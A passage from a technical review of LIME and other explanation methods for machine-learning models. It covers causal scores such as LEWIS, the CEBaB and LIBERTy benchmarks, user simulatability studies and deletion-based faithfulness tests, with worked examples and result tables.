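Mothilal and colleagues ran the same comparison on three public datasets. Adult-Income concerns whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, German-Credit whether a bank customer is a good risk, and LendingClub whether a borrower repaid a loan. After processing, the datasets had 8, 20 and 8 features. They used 200 test inputs from each dataset and set the search methods to generate between one and eight different altered copies of each input.

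They tested the features that LIME and SHAP ranked first, second and third for necessity and sufficiency. To test necessity, they let the search change only one of these features, and the score was the share of requested copies that flipped the prediction. To test sufficiency, they fixed that feature and let the search change all the others. The score was the success rate with every feature free minus the success rate with this one fixed. If a feature secures the prediction by itself, fixing it would make flipping impossible, and the score would be close to 1.

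On German-Credit, none of the three top features reached a necessity of 50%, and many stayed below 30%. Changing the other 17 features together flipped the prediction almost every time. On LendingClub, for 98% of the inputs, LIME ranked first the loan grade, which the lending company sets from the credit score and other information. Changing the grade alone flipped nearly every prediction when the search needed to find only one altered copy. Sufficiency was near zero for the top features on Adult-Income and German-Credit. Even the loan grade's sufficiency stayed below 20% when DiCE did the search.

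Mothilal and colleagues conclude that the features LIME ranks highest are often neither necessary nor sufficient. That is true on their definitions, but hardly any feature could pass their sufficiency test. The test holds one feature fixed while a search can change the other 19, and only a few combinations that change the prediction are enough to count against the fixed feature. Comparing one top feature with the 17 others together is lopsided for the same reason.

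A fairer comparison is between single features, and LIME did reasonably well on it. Changing a higher-ranked feature generally flipped more predictions. The exception was LIME's second-ranked feature on Adult-Income, which was education for most people.

Asking for several altered copies also disadvantages features with few values. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so a search for eight different copies that differ from the original only in that feature can find at most one, or 12.5%.

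This may matter for the paper's most striking result, which comes from a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will need a hospital bed. LIME's third-ranked feature flipped almost twice as many predictions as its first or second. For about 26% of the patients, the third-ranked feature was the Emergency Severity Index, the triage nurse's rating of urgency. Mothilal and colleagues treat the result as an anomaly in LIME's ranking. Part of the gap could come from the counting, since the index has more than two levels, while 200 of the 222 features record only the presence or absence of a complaint.

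The hospital data also show how a correct weight can lead readers to a wrong conclusion. LIME ranked the complaints above demographic features such as race, gender and insurance status. DiCE and SHAP both gave the demographic features a larger role, and DiCE found predictions that changed when those features changed. A low average weight doesn't rule out a decisive effect on some patients, so LIME's ranking doesn't show that the network hardly uses demographic information or is fair in that respect. A safer check on fairness is to change a demographic feature and see whether the prediction changes.

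Comparing LIME with SHAP doesn't settle the disagreement. SHAP's importance scores were almost uncorrelated with LIME's on the hospital data, although the two methods agreed closely on the datasets with 8 features. Both assume the same graph, with no arrows between the inputs, so their differences must come from the sampling, the weighting of perturbations or the replacement values. Mothilal and colleagues used the median as SHAP's replacement value to save time, and they acknowledge that this may have weakened SHAP.

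### Effects that pass through other attributes

LIME and a causal method can disagree about the world only when the causal method models how the attributes affect one another. LEWIS, a system built by Galhotra and colleagues, does this with a causal graph of the attributes. It also needs f's past inputs and outputs, but not the structural equations.

LEWIS computes three scores for an attribute X with a better value x and a worse value x′. The letter k stands for the other known attributes of the person or group:

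- Necessity is P(refused if X were x′ | X = x, approved, k).
- Sufficiency is P(approved if X were x | X = x′, refused, k).
- Necessity and sufficiency is P(approved if X were x, and refused if X were x′ | k).

In the loan example above, where age raises savings, the 0.375 for the older applicant is the necessity of age. Sufficiency is calculated from the younger applicants whom f refuses, 50 in every 100. If they had been older, f would have approved 30 of those 50, so the sufficiency of age is 0.6. The third score is 0.3, the share of all applicants whose result depends on age.

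Galhotra and colleagues illustrate the scores with two loan applicants. Maeve's application was rejected, and the purpose of her loan has a sufficiency of 28%, which means she would have had a 28% chance of approval if the purpose had been furniture. Irrfan's application was approved, and his credit history has a necessity of 53%, which means he would have had a 53% chance of refusal if his history had been worse.

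LEWIS thus defines "necessity" differently from Mothilal and colleagues. Their score is the success rate of a search that changes one input and holds the rest fixed. In LEWIS, changing credit history can also change whatever it influences, so the score covers the total effect.

Because of this, LEWIS can assess attributes that f doesn't take as inputs. Galhotra and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of a shop that adjusted its online prices according to how close customers lived to its competitors. The pricing program never used income, but people on lower incomes tended to live farther from the competing shops, so the prices put them at a disadvantage. LIME can't give income a weight because there is no column for it. With data on income and an arrow from income to distance, LEWIS can give it a score.

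To get exact scores from past data, LEWIS has to assume that moving an attribute to a better value never turns an approval into a refusal. Otherwise it can only give a range. If the user supplies no graph, LEWIS also assumes no confounding. Galhotra and colleagues admit that the scores then measure a correlation between the attribute and f's decisions among otherwise similar people, which has a causal meaning only if the assumptions are true.

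"Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals" compares LEWIS with LIME and SHAP on the German credit data (1,000 people, 20 attributes) and the Adult income data (about 48,000 people, 14 attributes). For both datasets, f is a random forest and the causal graph comes from an earlier paper on fairness. The comparison with LIME covers one favourable and one unfavourable prediction from each dataset. Because the scores are on different scales, the paper compares only the order of the attributes, ranking each attribute in LEWIS by its highest necessity-and-sufficiency score over all pairs of values.

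For the person with the unfavourable credit prediction, LEWIS ranked age and the status of the current account among the most harmful attributes. Galhotra and colleagues explain that people tend to acquire better savings, credit histories and housing as they get older, and that neither LIME nor SHAP accounts for this. For the person with a high predicted income, LEWIS ranked age, sex and country highly because they influence occupation and marital status in the causal graph. LIME and SHAP ranked occupation and marital status higher.

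These rankings are compatible. LIME's weights describe how f uses each column, and LEWIS also includes the causal paths into those columns from other variables. If f relies on marital status, and age influences marital status, then both matter. However, LEWIS's ranking depends on the accuracy of the borrowed graph, which LIME doesn't use. Four predictions are also too few to show how often the methods differ. The true effects in these datasets are unknown, so Galhotra and colleagues judged the rankings by whether they agreed with intuition and earlier studies, which tests only their plausibility.

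Galhotra and colleagues ran one test with known answers, though it didn't include LIME. They generated 10,000 artificial credit records in which age and sex influence the score only through account status and savings. LEWIS's scores were close to the true ones. SHAP ranked account status above age and sex, which it scored near zero. Galhotra and colleagues count this against SHAP, but zero is the correct direct effect of age and sex on this model's output. The true scores included the indirect effects, which a method that measures only f's use of its inputs cannot capture.

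Galhotra and colleagues deliberately violated the assumption about better values. As long as the probability of a violation stayed below 0.25, the estimates remained within 5% of the truth and the order of the attributes didn't change. They did not test a wrong graph in the same way, and in the loan example a wrong graph changes the answer from 0.375 to 0.

Including the indirect paths also makes LEWIS's scores less specific to the individual. The formula for its exact scores allows k to contain only attributes that X doesn't influence. If age influences savings, employment and housing, k must exclude all three when LEWIS scores Maeve's age. The result describes applicants who resemble her in the remaining respects but may have much more money in the bank, whereas LIME starts from Maeve's own row of the table.

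LIME's weights are still a poor guide for Maeve if she wants to know how to get the loan. She can't tell from a negative weight on her savings how much more to save, or what else would change if she did. For such cases, LEWIS searches for the easiest set of changes with a sufficiency above a chosen threshold, such as 90%. The user specifies which attributes the search may change. For Maeve, these might be her savings and the loan's amount, duration and purpose, but not her age, however high LEWIS ranks it.

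## How accurate are property-level explanations when the true effect is known?

Measuring an explanation's accuracy requires a reference effect, which is the difference in f's output between the original text and a version with one property changed. The explanation method estimates this difference from the original text alone. Its error is the distance between the estimate and the reference effect.

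### From an edited review to an error

CEBaB contains 15,089 restaurant reviews, some original and some edited by people. Five people checked each edit, and Abraham and colleagues report that for 99% of the edits, most of the five agreed that the property now had the intended value.

Suppose that f sorts reviews into bad, middling and good. It returns the probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) for a review with a rude waiter and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for the edited version with a friendly one. The reference effect is the difference, (−0.1, −0.2, +0.3). An explanation method estimates (−0.1, −0.1, +0.2). Abraham and colleagues compare the two lists in three ways:

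- The L2 distance is the length of the difference between the lists, here √(0² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14. It depends on both the direction and the size of the effect.
- The cosine distance depends only on direction. Here it is 0.02, because the estimate moves probability between the classes in nearly the right proportions.
- The norm difference depends only on size. The reference has a length of 0.37 and the estimate 0.24, so the error is 0.13.

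These effects on the model differ from the effects on people. Changing the service from bad to good raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but it added 1.42 stars to the prediction of BERT, a Google language model that Abraham and colleagues had trained on the reviews.

The edits also add some noise. The collection contains 176 pairs of edits made to the same review with the same goal. The two majority ratings differ by at most one star in most pairs, and the average ratings usually differ only slightly. But one star is as large as the average effect of the service, so a single edit gives only a rough reference for the effect on a single review.

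### Six methods and a simple baseline

Abraham and colleagues tested six published methods in 2022. As a baseline, they took another guest's review that matched the desired version on all four properties, as predicted by a classifier, and used f's output on it. These are the errors in explaining BERT's five-star predictions, where lower is better and the last column averages the other three:

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference | Average |
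|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a similar review | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

INLP erases a property from f's internal representation, as LEACE does. CONEXP subtracts f's average output on reviews with bad service from its average output on reviews with good service, so confounding can distort the estimate. ConceptSHAP divides a prediction among properties using Shapley values.

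Most of the methods did not beat the baseline, which Abraham and colleagues took as a sign that the field needs better methods. But the comparison was not entirely even. Matching and the S-Learner use the new value of the property and the predicted values of the others. TCAV and ConceptSHAP don't use the new value, so they give the same answer whether the service becomes good or goes unmentioned. INLP and CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing a property. Some of their error comes from using them to estimate effects they were not designed to estimate.

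The matching baseline also did worse on some measures than its overall rank suggests. For an LSTM, an older type of neural network, CausaLM had an L2 distance and a norm difference of 0.76 each and a cosine distance of 1.00. Estimates close to zero produce this pattern, because the error is then the length of the true effect. Matching, which uses a similar review, had an L2 distance of 0.86 for the same network, so reporting that no property had any effect would have been more accurate on this measure.

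### The S-Learner as a LIME over properties

For each star rating, the S-Learner's logistic regression computes a score

s = w₀ + w(food) + w(ambiance) + w(service) + w(noise),

where each property contributes one weight if it is positive, another if it is negative and another if the review doesn't mention it. It then converts the scores to probabilities. For a friendly waiter, the weight for good service takes the place of the weight for bad service.

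Abraham and colleagues note that the S-Learner rests on the same intuition as LIME. Both use a surrogate that adds up weights, for the words present in LIME and for property values in the S-Learner. But the S-Learner is fitted to f's outputs on complete reviews instead of fragments, so the out-of-distribution problem doesn't arise during fitting.

The S-Learner lacks two advantages of LIME. LIME chooses its masks at random, but the properties of real reviews are correlated, so the S-Learner's regression can separate the effect of service from that of food only if its additive form is about right. The S-Learner also fits one regression to the whole collection, without a kernel to concentrate the fit around one review, so two reviews with the same four property values get the same estimated effects, however differently they are written.

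Even so, the S-Learner had the lowest L2 error for each of the four models that predicted five-star ratings. A simple additive surrogate can therefore do comparatively well on this task when its inputs are the right properties. This result doesn't apply to LIME, because the S-Learner relies on a classifier trained on human labels to recognise food, service, ambiance and noise.

### Language models take the lead

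The six methods did not use edited reviews in training. Later in 2022, Wu and colleagues showed how much such reviews help. They trained their causal proxy, the second network that learns to predict f's response to a change, on human edits. This reduced the L2 error for BERT to 0.45, from a previous best of 0.74, and gave a cosine distance of 0.35 and a norm difference of 0.24. When they trained the proxy on matched reviews instead, the version that receives the change as a marker in the text had an L2 error of 0.63, a cosine distance of 0.46 and a norm difference of 0.39.

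Adding the same human edits to the S-Learner's training data lowered its L2 error only from 0.74 to 0.73, because the surrogate uses only the values of four properties.

Wu and colleagues also asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, to rewrite each review, and then ran f on the result. When the prompt included human edits as examples, this simple procedure was nearly as accurate as the proxies. For explanations of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, the rewrites had an L2 error of 0.43, compared with 0.41 for the proxy that stores each property in reserved internal values.

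Gat and colleagues made the comparison between rewriting and matching more systematic. They explained five models, including two versions of Llama 2 from Meta, and averaged the three error measures over 24 changes of property values:

| Method | One changed text | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
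| Matching, trained on ChatGPT's rewrites | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted properties | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Language models were clearly the most accurate. The best of them was T5, a small Google model trained on pairs of reviews and human edits, which was more accurate than the much larger ChatGPT. Matching is up to 1,000 times faster, and it improves a lot with better candidates. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the reviews their matching method could choose from, its error fell to 0.09. This can't be done in practice, because the effect only needs to be estimated when no such edits exist.

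A surprisingly large part of the gains comes from averaging. Averaging ten randomly chosen reviews with the right value for the changed property gave an error of 0.54, almost as low as the 0.52 of the best single match. A single review has many accidental features, and averaging ten reviews partly cancels their effects.

### LIBERTy

Toker and colleagues object that CEBaB's references are themselves approximations. In LIBERTy, which they published at the ACL conference in July 2026, the changed text follows from explicit equations. The figures below are from the preprint.

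The benchmark has three datasets. The first contains interviews between nurses and a human resources department, and f predicts whether the nurse will experience violence at work. The second contains posts on a medical forum, and f predicts migraine, sinusitis or influenza. The third contains the CVs described earlier. GPT-4o wrote all the texts, which average more than 300 words. The test sets contain 1,317, 932 and 998 pairs of an original text and its counterfactual.

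The five models being explained date from 2024 or earlier. Toker and colleagues trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5 on texts from the same equations, and used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without further training. The models vary widely in how they respond to a property. In the nurse interviews, changing the gender shifts the outcome probabilities by a total of 1.27 according to the equations, compared with 1.31 in Qwen's predictions, 0.59 in GPT-4o's and 0.23 in Llama's.

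Toker and colleagues conclude that language models used without further training are less sensitive to demographic properties, probably because of how their developers trained them to behave. In their own figures, however, changing a nurse's race shifted GPT-4o's predictions by 0.72, more than any other model's and more than the 0.48 in the equations.

The benchmark uses two scores. The error distance averages the same three measures as before. Order-faithfulness tests whether an explanation puts the effects of two changes in the right order for each class. For example, the friendly waiter has a reference effect of (−0.1, −0.2, +0.3), and a second change has a reference effect of (−0.3, −0.1, +0.4). Subtracting the second from the first gives (+0.2, −0.1, −0.1). If the explanation's estimates are (−0.1, −0.1, +0.2) and (−0.2, −0.2, +0.4), their difference is (+0.1, +0.1, −0.2). The signs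 agree for two of the three classes, so the score is 0.67. Signs unrelated to the reference would agree about half the time.

Gat and colleagues introduced order-faithfulness, defining it for average effects. They proved that explanations from approximate counterfactuals always have it, and that any method using only observed data lacks it in some situations. The proof assumes that f's average output is the same on the approximate texts as on the true ones. LIBERTy tests whether a language model's rewrites satisfy that assumption.

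Toker and colleagues tested eight methods. Seven of them can explain single predictions:

| Method | Error, all data | Order, all data | Error, disease | Order, disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Matching, property probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Matching, predicted property values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Matching, sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
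| Matching, general language model | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Linear erasure (LEACE) | – | – | 0.65 | 0.46 |

LEACE has scores only for the disease data and the three trained models. The eighth method, ConceptSHAP, gives one ranking of the properties for the whole dataset. For DeBERTa's disease predictions, ConceptSHAP's top three symptoms included only one of the true top three, while the best matching method found all three.

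Gemini's rewrites ranked the effects no better than chance overall and worse than chance on the disease posts. The best matching method did much better, but part of its lead may depend on which models were tested. It measures similarity with a DeBERTa network trained on the same task as the explained models. Its error was 0.16 when the explained model was also a DeBERTa but 0.48 when it was GPT-4o, close to the next-best method's 0.52.

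### Why did the order reverse?

Rewriting was more accurate than matching on CEBaB but less accurate on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues suggest that CEBaB favors methods that imitate human editors, because crowdworkers and language models both change a few words and leave the rest alone. The model's rewrite then resembles the reference even if neither resembles what the reviewer would have written. This fits earlier results, in which T5 did best after learning from human edits, and the proxies of Wu and colleagues were more accurate when trained on such edits than on matched reviews.

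In LIBERTy, by contrast, the reference is the total effect, which depends on equations that Gemini isn't given. An accurate estimate of the direct effect then counts as an error.

However, this can't be the main reason for Gemini's low scores. Of the seven symptoms in the disease data, only light sensitivity and nasal congestion influence another symptom (headache). Changing any of the other five changes nothing else in the equations, yet Gemini's rewrites did worst on this dataset. Matching on every other property also holds the mediators fixed, but on the CVs it still did better than rewriting.

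Toker and colleagues' comparison of instructions to Gemini, run on the CVs with the three trained models, supports the same conclusion. They describe the instruction that mentions both confounders and mediators as the best and used it for the main results. But the instruction to fix all other properties had a lower error (0.54 versus 0.57) and a higher order-faithfulness (0.58 versus 0.54). Letting Gemini guess what else should change apparently made the results worse. A better prompt would not have closed the gap to the best matching method, which had an error of 0.35 and an order-faithfulness of 0.72 on the CVs.

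The way GPT-4o writes may matter more. It wrote each counterfactual from the list of properties instead of editing the original. One published example removes slight weakness from a patient's list of symptoms. The new post leaves out her tiredness but also adds a sentence about the fulfilment she finds in helping her own patients. Such additions may change f's output, and the reference effect includes that change. Gemini's edits would not contain them. The texts available for matching also came from GPT-4o, so they are written in the same style as the counterfactuals.

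The benchmarks also differ in other ways, including the length of the texts, the prediction task and the language model that does the rewriting. The matching methods also rank differently on the two benchmarks. On CEBaB, Gat and colleagues found that training a sentence-similarity network to predict the stars made it worse at finding single matches, raising the error from 0.59 to 0.66, whereas on LIBERTy a network trained on the task performed best of all. Finding the cause of the reversal would require changing these conditions one at a time. Until that is done, neither benchmark gives a reliable ranking for a new kind of text.

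### What invented data cannot test

Toker and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter how well their causal graphs match the world, because the benchmark measures effects on f. This is true for the texts in the benchmark.

The methods might rank differently on real CVs. LIBERTy draws the narrative template and the persona independently of the listed properties, and GPT-4o is told nothing else about an applicant. Matching can therefore fail because of poor matches, but not because of a hidden common cause. In real reviews, guests who praise the service may also write longer or warmer texts for reasons that no list of properties includes. This would hurt matching in particular, and could be another reason it did worse on CEBaB.

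The prompts for Gemini likewise draw on the true graph, so they name the right confounders and mediators. For real texts, a researcher would have to guess them. LIBERTy doesn't show how much a wrong guess would reduce accuracy.

Toker and colleagues asked 13 people to check samples of the texts. The annotators found 94% of the property values overall, but only 85% in the CVs. An effect attributed to education can therefore come from a pair of CVs in which the degree isn't clear to a reader. The annotators also rated how believable each counterfactual was as a text by the same person in a parallel world. The average rating of 4.4 out of 5 supports the realism of the texts but not the accuracy of the equations.

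### What a test of LIME would require

Neither benchmark includes LIME. Abraham and colleagues tested only methods that estimate the effects of listed properties, and Toker and colleagues chose from methods that had done well on CEBaB and had usable code. LIME assigns weights to words, so scoring it against the true effect of a property requires a rule for converting word weights into a property effect, and the score would depend on that rule.

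In the invented attribution for the lobster review at the start, "excellent" got +1.2 stars, "lobster" +0.1 and "rude" −0.5. To estimate what happens if the review no longer mentions the food, we could add up the weights of the words about food and reverse the sign. But "excellent" describes both the lobster and the decor. The estimate is −0.1 if we don't count it as a word about food, −1.3 if we count it fully, and −0.7 if we split it equally between food and decor. The human editor removed "lobster" and kept "excellent", and people's rating fell by one star. LIME's weights are the same in all three calculations, so the rule for adding them up could cause a large error by itself.

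The rule would also have to be limited to removals, because the weights measure the effect of removing words and can't predict the effect of adding "friendly". A fair test would therefore use only edits that remove all mention of a property. CEBaB has enough of these, since one version doesn't mention the property in about 5,900 of its 9,800 edit pairs. In LIBERTy, only the disease data would be suitable, because a patient may not have a given symptom, while an applicant always has an age.

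For a property such as gender in a CV, the fair reference would instead be the direct effect, because words that reveal the applicant's gender can't carry an effect that passes through the degree. Toker and colleagues could use the equations to generate this reference by changing the gender and holding education fixed.

Order-faithfulness would suit LIME better than the error distance, because LIME's weights can be in the correct order without having the same scale as the effects. Evaluators would still have to run LIME separately for each class and report its settings. A useful control would delete all the words about a property at once and run f on the rest. If this control predicted the reference effects as well as LIME did, LIME's thousands of perturbations would have added nothing for this purpose.

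Wu and colleagues connect words to properties differently, using Integrated Gradients rather than LIME. Integrated Gradients computes word weights from the slopes of a network's output, and they count only the influence that passes through the internal values reserved for one property. In a review that complains of loud music and praises friendly waiters and delicious pasta, "loud" got the most negative weight for noise, and "friendly" and "waiters" got high weights for service. "Delicious" also wrongly counted towards service. The method needs access to the inside of a specially trained proxy, and this is a single example without a reference effect. LIME uses only f's outputs, so it would have to get the same connection from people or from a classifier that labels the words.

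## What does it show when a method beats LIME?

When a paper reports that a new method beats LIME, the method has scored higher than LIME on some test. Depending on the test, the score measures whether an explanation finds the words that a simple model uses, whether it helps people with a task, whether the model's output changes when the highlighted words are removed, or whether people would have highlighted the same words.

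LIME became the usual baseline mostly for practical reasons. It needs only a model's outputs, it works on text, images and tables, and its code is public. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) adds that LIME is fast compared with computing exact Shapley values. In *Why model why?*, Dieber and Kirrane (2020) found ten papers that evaluated their own explanation method, six of which compared it with LIME. Not counting the experiments in the original LIME paper, they found only one paper in their review that evaluated LIME itself, and it did so to demonstrate a new taxonomy of explanation methods.

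Beating standard LIME doesn't show that a new variant improves on the dozens of earlier ones. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of LIME's variants, so many papers that propose a variant compare it only with standard LIME. They also counted 21,343 papers that had cited LIME by January 2025, but that popularity doesn't make it a hard baseline to beat.

### Finding the words that a model uses

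Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models where they knew which words each prediction depended on. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs, and limited each classifier to at most ten words of any one review. Each explanation could also list ten words. They scored each explanation by recall, the share of the words used by the classifier that appeared in the list. LIME's recall was above 90% for both types of classifier on both sets of reviews.

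One competing method repeatedly deleted the word that contributed most to the prediction. It did much worse on decision trees, where deleting a single word often changes nothing. LIME deletes many words at once, so it can detect words that matter only in combination.

This test measures faithfulness, because the right answer comes from the classifier rather than from human opinion. But it is an easy case for LIME. The classifiers' only input was which words a review contained, and LIME switches those same words on and off, so the out-of-distribution problem hardly arises. The explanation was also long enough to include every word that mattered, and recall ignores the sign and size of the weights. If a tree used four words, a list with those four and six irrelevant ones would score 100%. Ribeiro and colleagues also tuned LIME's settings and used 15,000 perturbations, three times the default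 for text. A language model that responds to word order offers none of these advantages, and nobody can extract a list of ten words from its internals to check the explanation against.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated the user with a program. They declared a random quarter of the words untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if deleting those words changed it. The simulated user dropped the same words from LIME's surrogate and checked whether the surrogate's prediction changed. LIME scored highest for all four kinds of classifier, but the test depends on predicting what f returns when words are missing, which is what the surrogate learns to do. Two of the competing methods gave lists of words without weights, so the simulated user rejected every prediction whose list contained an untrustworthy word. That rule could lower their scores even if the lists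 were good.

### Helping people

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked people to choose between two classifiers of messages about Christianity and atheism. One was the classifier that relied on words such as "Posting", and the other was trained on data from which the researchers had removed many of these misleading words. The original classifier did better on held-back messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on web pages about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%), so anyone who chose by accuracy on held-back messages would have picked the wrong one.

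Workers recruited online, 100 in each condition, saw both classifiers' explanations for six messages, each up to six words long. They were good at identifying the better classifier. They did better with LIME than with the method that deletes one word at a time, and better when submodular pick was used to choose the messages. But nobody did the task without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped beyond reading the messages.

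Another group used LIME to improve the worse classifier by marking words for it to ignore. After three rounds totaling about 11 minutes, the retrained classifiers were much more accurate on the web pages. This is good evidence that LIME can be useful to people who know nothing about machine learning. The experiment compared only two ways of choosing which messages to show, so it provides no evidence that LIME is better than other methods.

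The study of wolves and huskies has a similar limit. The students trusted the bad classifier less after seeing LIME's explanations, but they had already answered the same questions about the same ten photographs, and no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations improve a model's simulatability, meaning how well people can predict its output. They collected 2,166 predictions in 39 tests with undergraduates. In one kind of test, students studied 16 cases along with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the new cases again. The explained cases had to differ from the test cases because LIME's output includes a predicted probability, which nearly reveals the answer. In the other kind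 of test, students predicted how the model would respond to an altered version of an input, before and after they saw an explanation of the original prediction.

The model was right on half of the inputs and wrong on the other half, so students couldn't succeed by guessing the true answer. The texts were sentences from film reviews, and the tables came from the Adult income data. Before seeing explanations, students predicted 63% of the outputs correctly for text and 71% for tables. The table gives the change in percentage points and the students' average rating of each method from 1 to 7:

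| Method | Change, text | Change, tables | Rating, text | Rating, tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Anchor (a rule that secures the prediction) | +1.7 | +5.0 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Prototype (a similar known case) | +3.7 | +1.7 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Decision boundary (steps to a different prediction) | −1.9 | +5.3 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

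LIME's gain on tabular data was the only statistically significant one in these columns, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20 points. Seeing the same cases a second time might help even without explanations, but the small gains for some other methods suggest that practice added little. The result doesn't show that LIME beats Anchor on tabular data, because Hase and Bansal tested each method against having no explanation, and the intervals for the two methods overlap widely.

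On text, LIME got the highest rating but raised students' accuracy by only one point. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students' ratings of an explanation predicted whether they answered correctly. So a survey in which people prefer a new method's explanations to LIME's is weak evidence that the method helps them understand the model.

One example shows how LIME can fail on text when words are replaced, because its weights describe the effect of deleting words. The model rated a film review positive, but switched to negative when "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" were replaced with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". LIME had listed all three original words, but with weights below 0.04, so a student had no reason to expect the switch.

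More recent studies of this kind mostly test the reasons that language models give for their own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) follows Hase and Bansal's two-phase design, with both people and language models making the predictions, but tests those reasons instead of LIME. *Proto-lm* (2023) did include LIME, along with two other established methods, when it asked people to reproduce a text classifier's outputs.

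Studies with people are hard to scale, so some researchers let a language model play the user. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares word weights put into sentences with reasons the model wrote itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that the model's written reasoning has been much more helpful for prediction in such comparisons, but its subtitle warns that simulated users can bypass explanations. A language model that can work out the answer from the input alone would score well whatever explanation it received.

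### Deleting the highlighted words

Deletion tests need no people. They remove words according to an explanation and measure the change in the output. Let s(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, and let R be the highlighted words. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss two measures that DeYoung and colleagues proposed in 2020:

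comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model needs the highlighted words. A low sufficiency score means that those words are enough without the rest.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations differently. Suppose a model gives the review "Superb, delicious dinner" a 0.9 probability of being positive. It also returns 0.9 for "superb" alone and for "delicious dinner", 0.5 for "dinner" alone, and 0.8 for "superb, delicious". An explanation that highlights "superb" has a sufficiency score of 0, and its comprehensiveness is also 0 because the model still returns 0.9 when "superb" is removed. An explanation that highlights "dinner" scores 0.4 on sufficiency and 0.1 on comprehensiveness. Lower sufficiency scores and higher comprehensiveness scores are better, so "superb" is the better explanation on the first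 measure and the worse one on the second.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such measures test different claims about the model, so an evaluator has to justify the choice between them. In the United States, for example, a lender that refuses a loan must state its principal reasons, and the purpose of that notice can help an evaluator decide which test is appropriate, though they find that it still leaves some choices open. This freedom is a problem if researchers choose the test after seeing the results. Knab and colleagues describe choosing measures that confirm a paper's claims as a widespread problem in the field.

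Deletion tests also favour methods that work by deleting words. The simplest such method deletes each word alone and ranks the words by how much the output falls. If the test then deletes only the top word, no other method can beat this one, because the method and the test perform the same calculation. LIME deletes many words at once and averages the results, so its advantage is smaller, but the test may still favour it over a method that replaces words with other words.

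Another measure, infidelity, is even closer to what LIME minimises. In its deletion form, it adds up the weights of the removed words, subtracts the actual fall in the output, squares the difference and averages over random removals. LIME's fit minimises nearly the same squared error, so if the test draws its removals as LIME does, a good score mainly shows that the fit worked.

LIME and deletion tests both remove words, so a deletion test can also miss an error it shares with LIME. If LIME gives positive weights to words that only hold the grammar together, because the model gives low ratings to ungrammatical text, a deletion test will confirm those weights.

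Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), reject deletion tests because it is unclear how to remove one thing completely without affecting others, and because the altered inputs may be so unrealistic that the model behaves unpredictably. They cite an attack in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on undesirable features. A deletion test that used similar inputs could miss that reliance.

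### Comparing with random words

Deleting words usually changes the output somewhat, whichever words they are. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare each explanation with random selections of the same size. They keep the top 20% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), remove or replace the rest, and calculate

retention = (s(kept words) − s(empty text)) / (s(x) − s(empty text)).

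The win rate is the share of random selections that the explanation beats. In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and an empty text 0.50. The explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words lowers the probability to 0.72, so the retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79, and the explanation beats 92% of the random selections. Replacing them with words from other texts instead lowers the probability to 0.61, which gives a retention of 0.39 and a win rate of 68%.

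Basu and Chakraborty ran both versions on seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks. The explanations came from the models' attention or from gradients, the slopes of the output. For the attention explanations, switching between deletion and replacement moved the win rate across 55%, their threshold for positive evidence, in 5 of the 28 pairs of model and task. The largest gap was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. On long film reviews, the same model had a higher win rate with replacement (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%).

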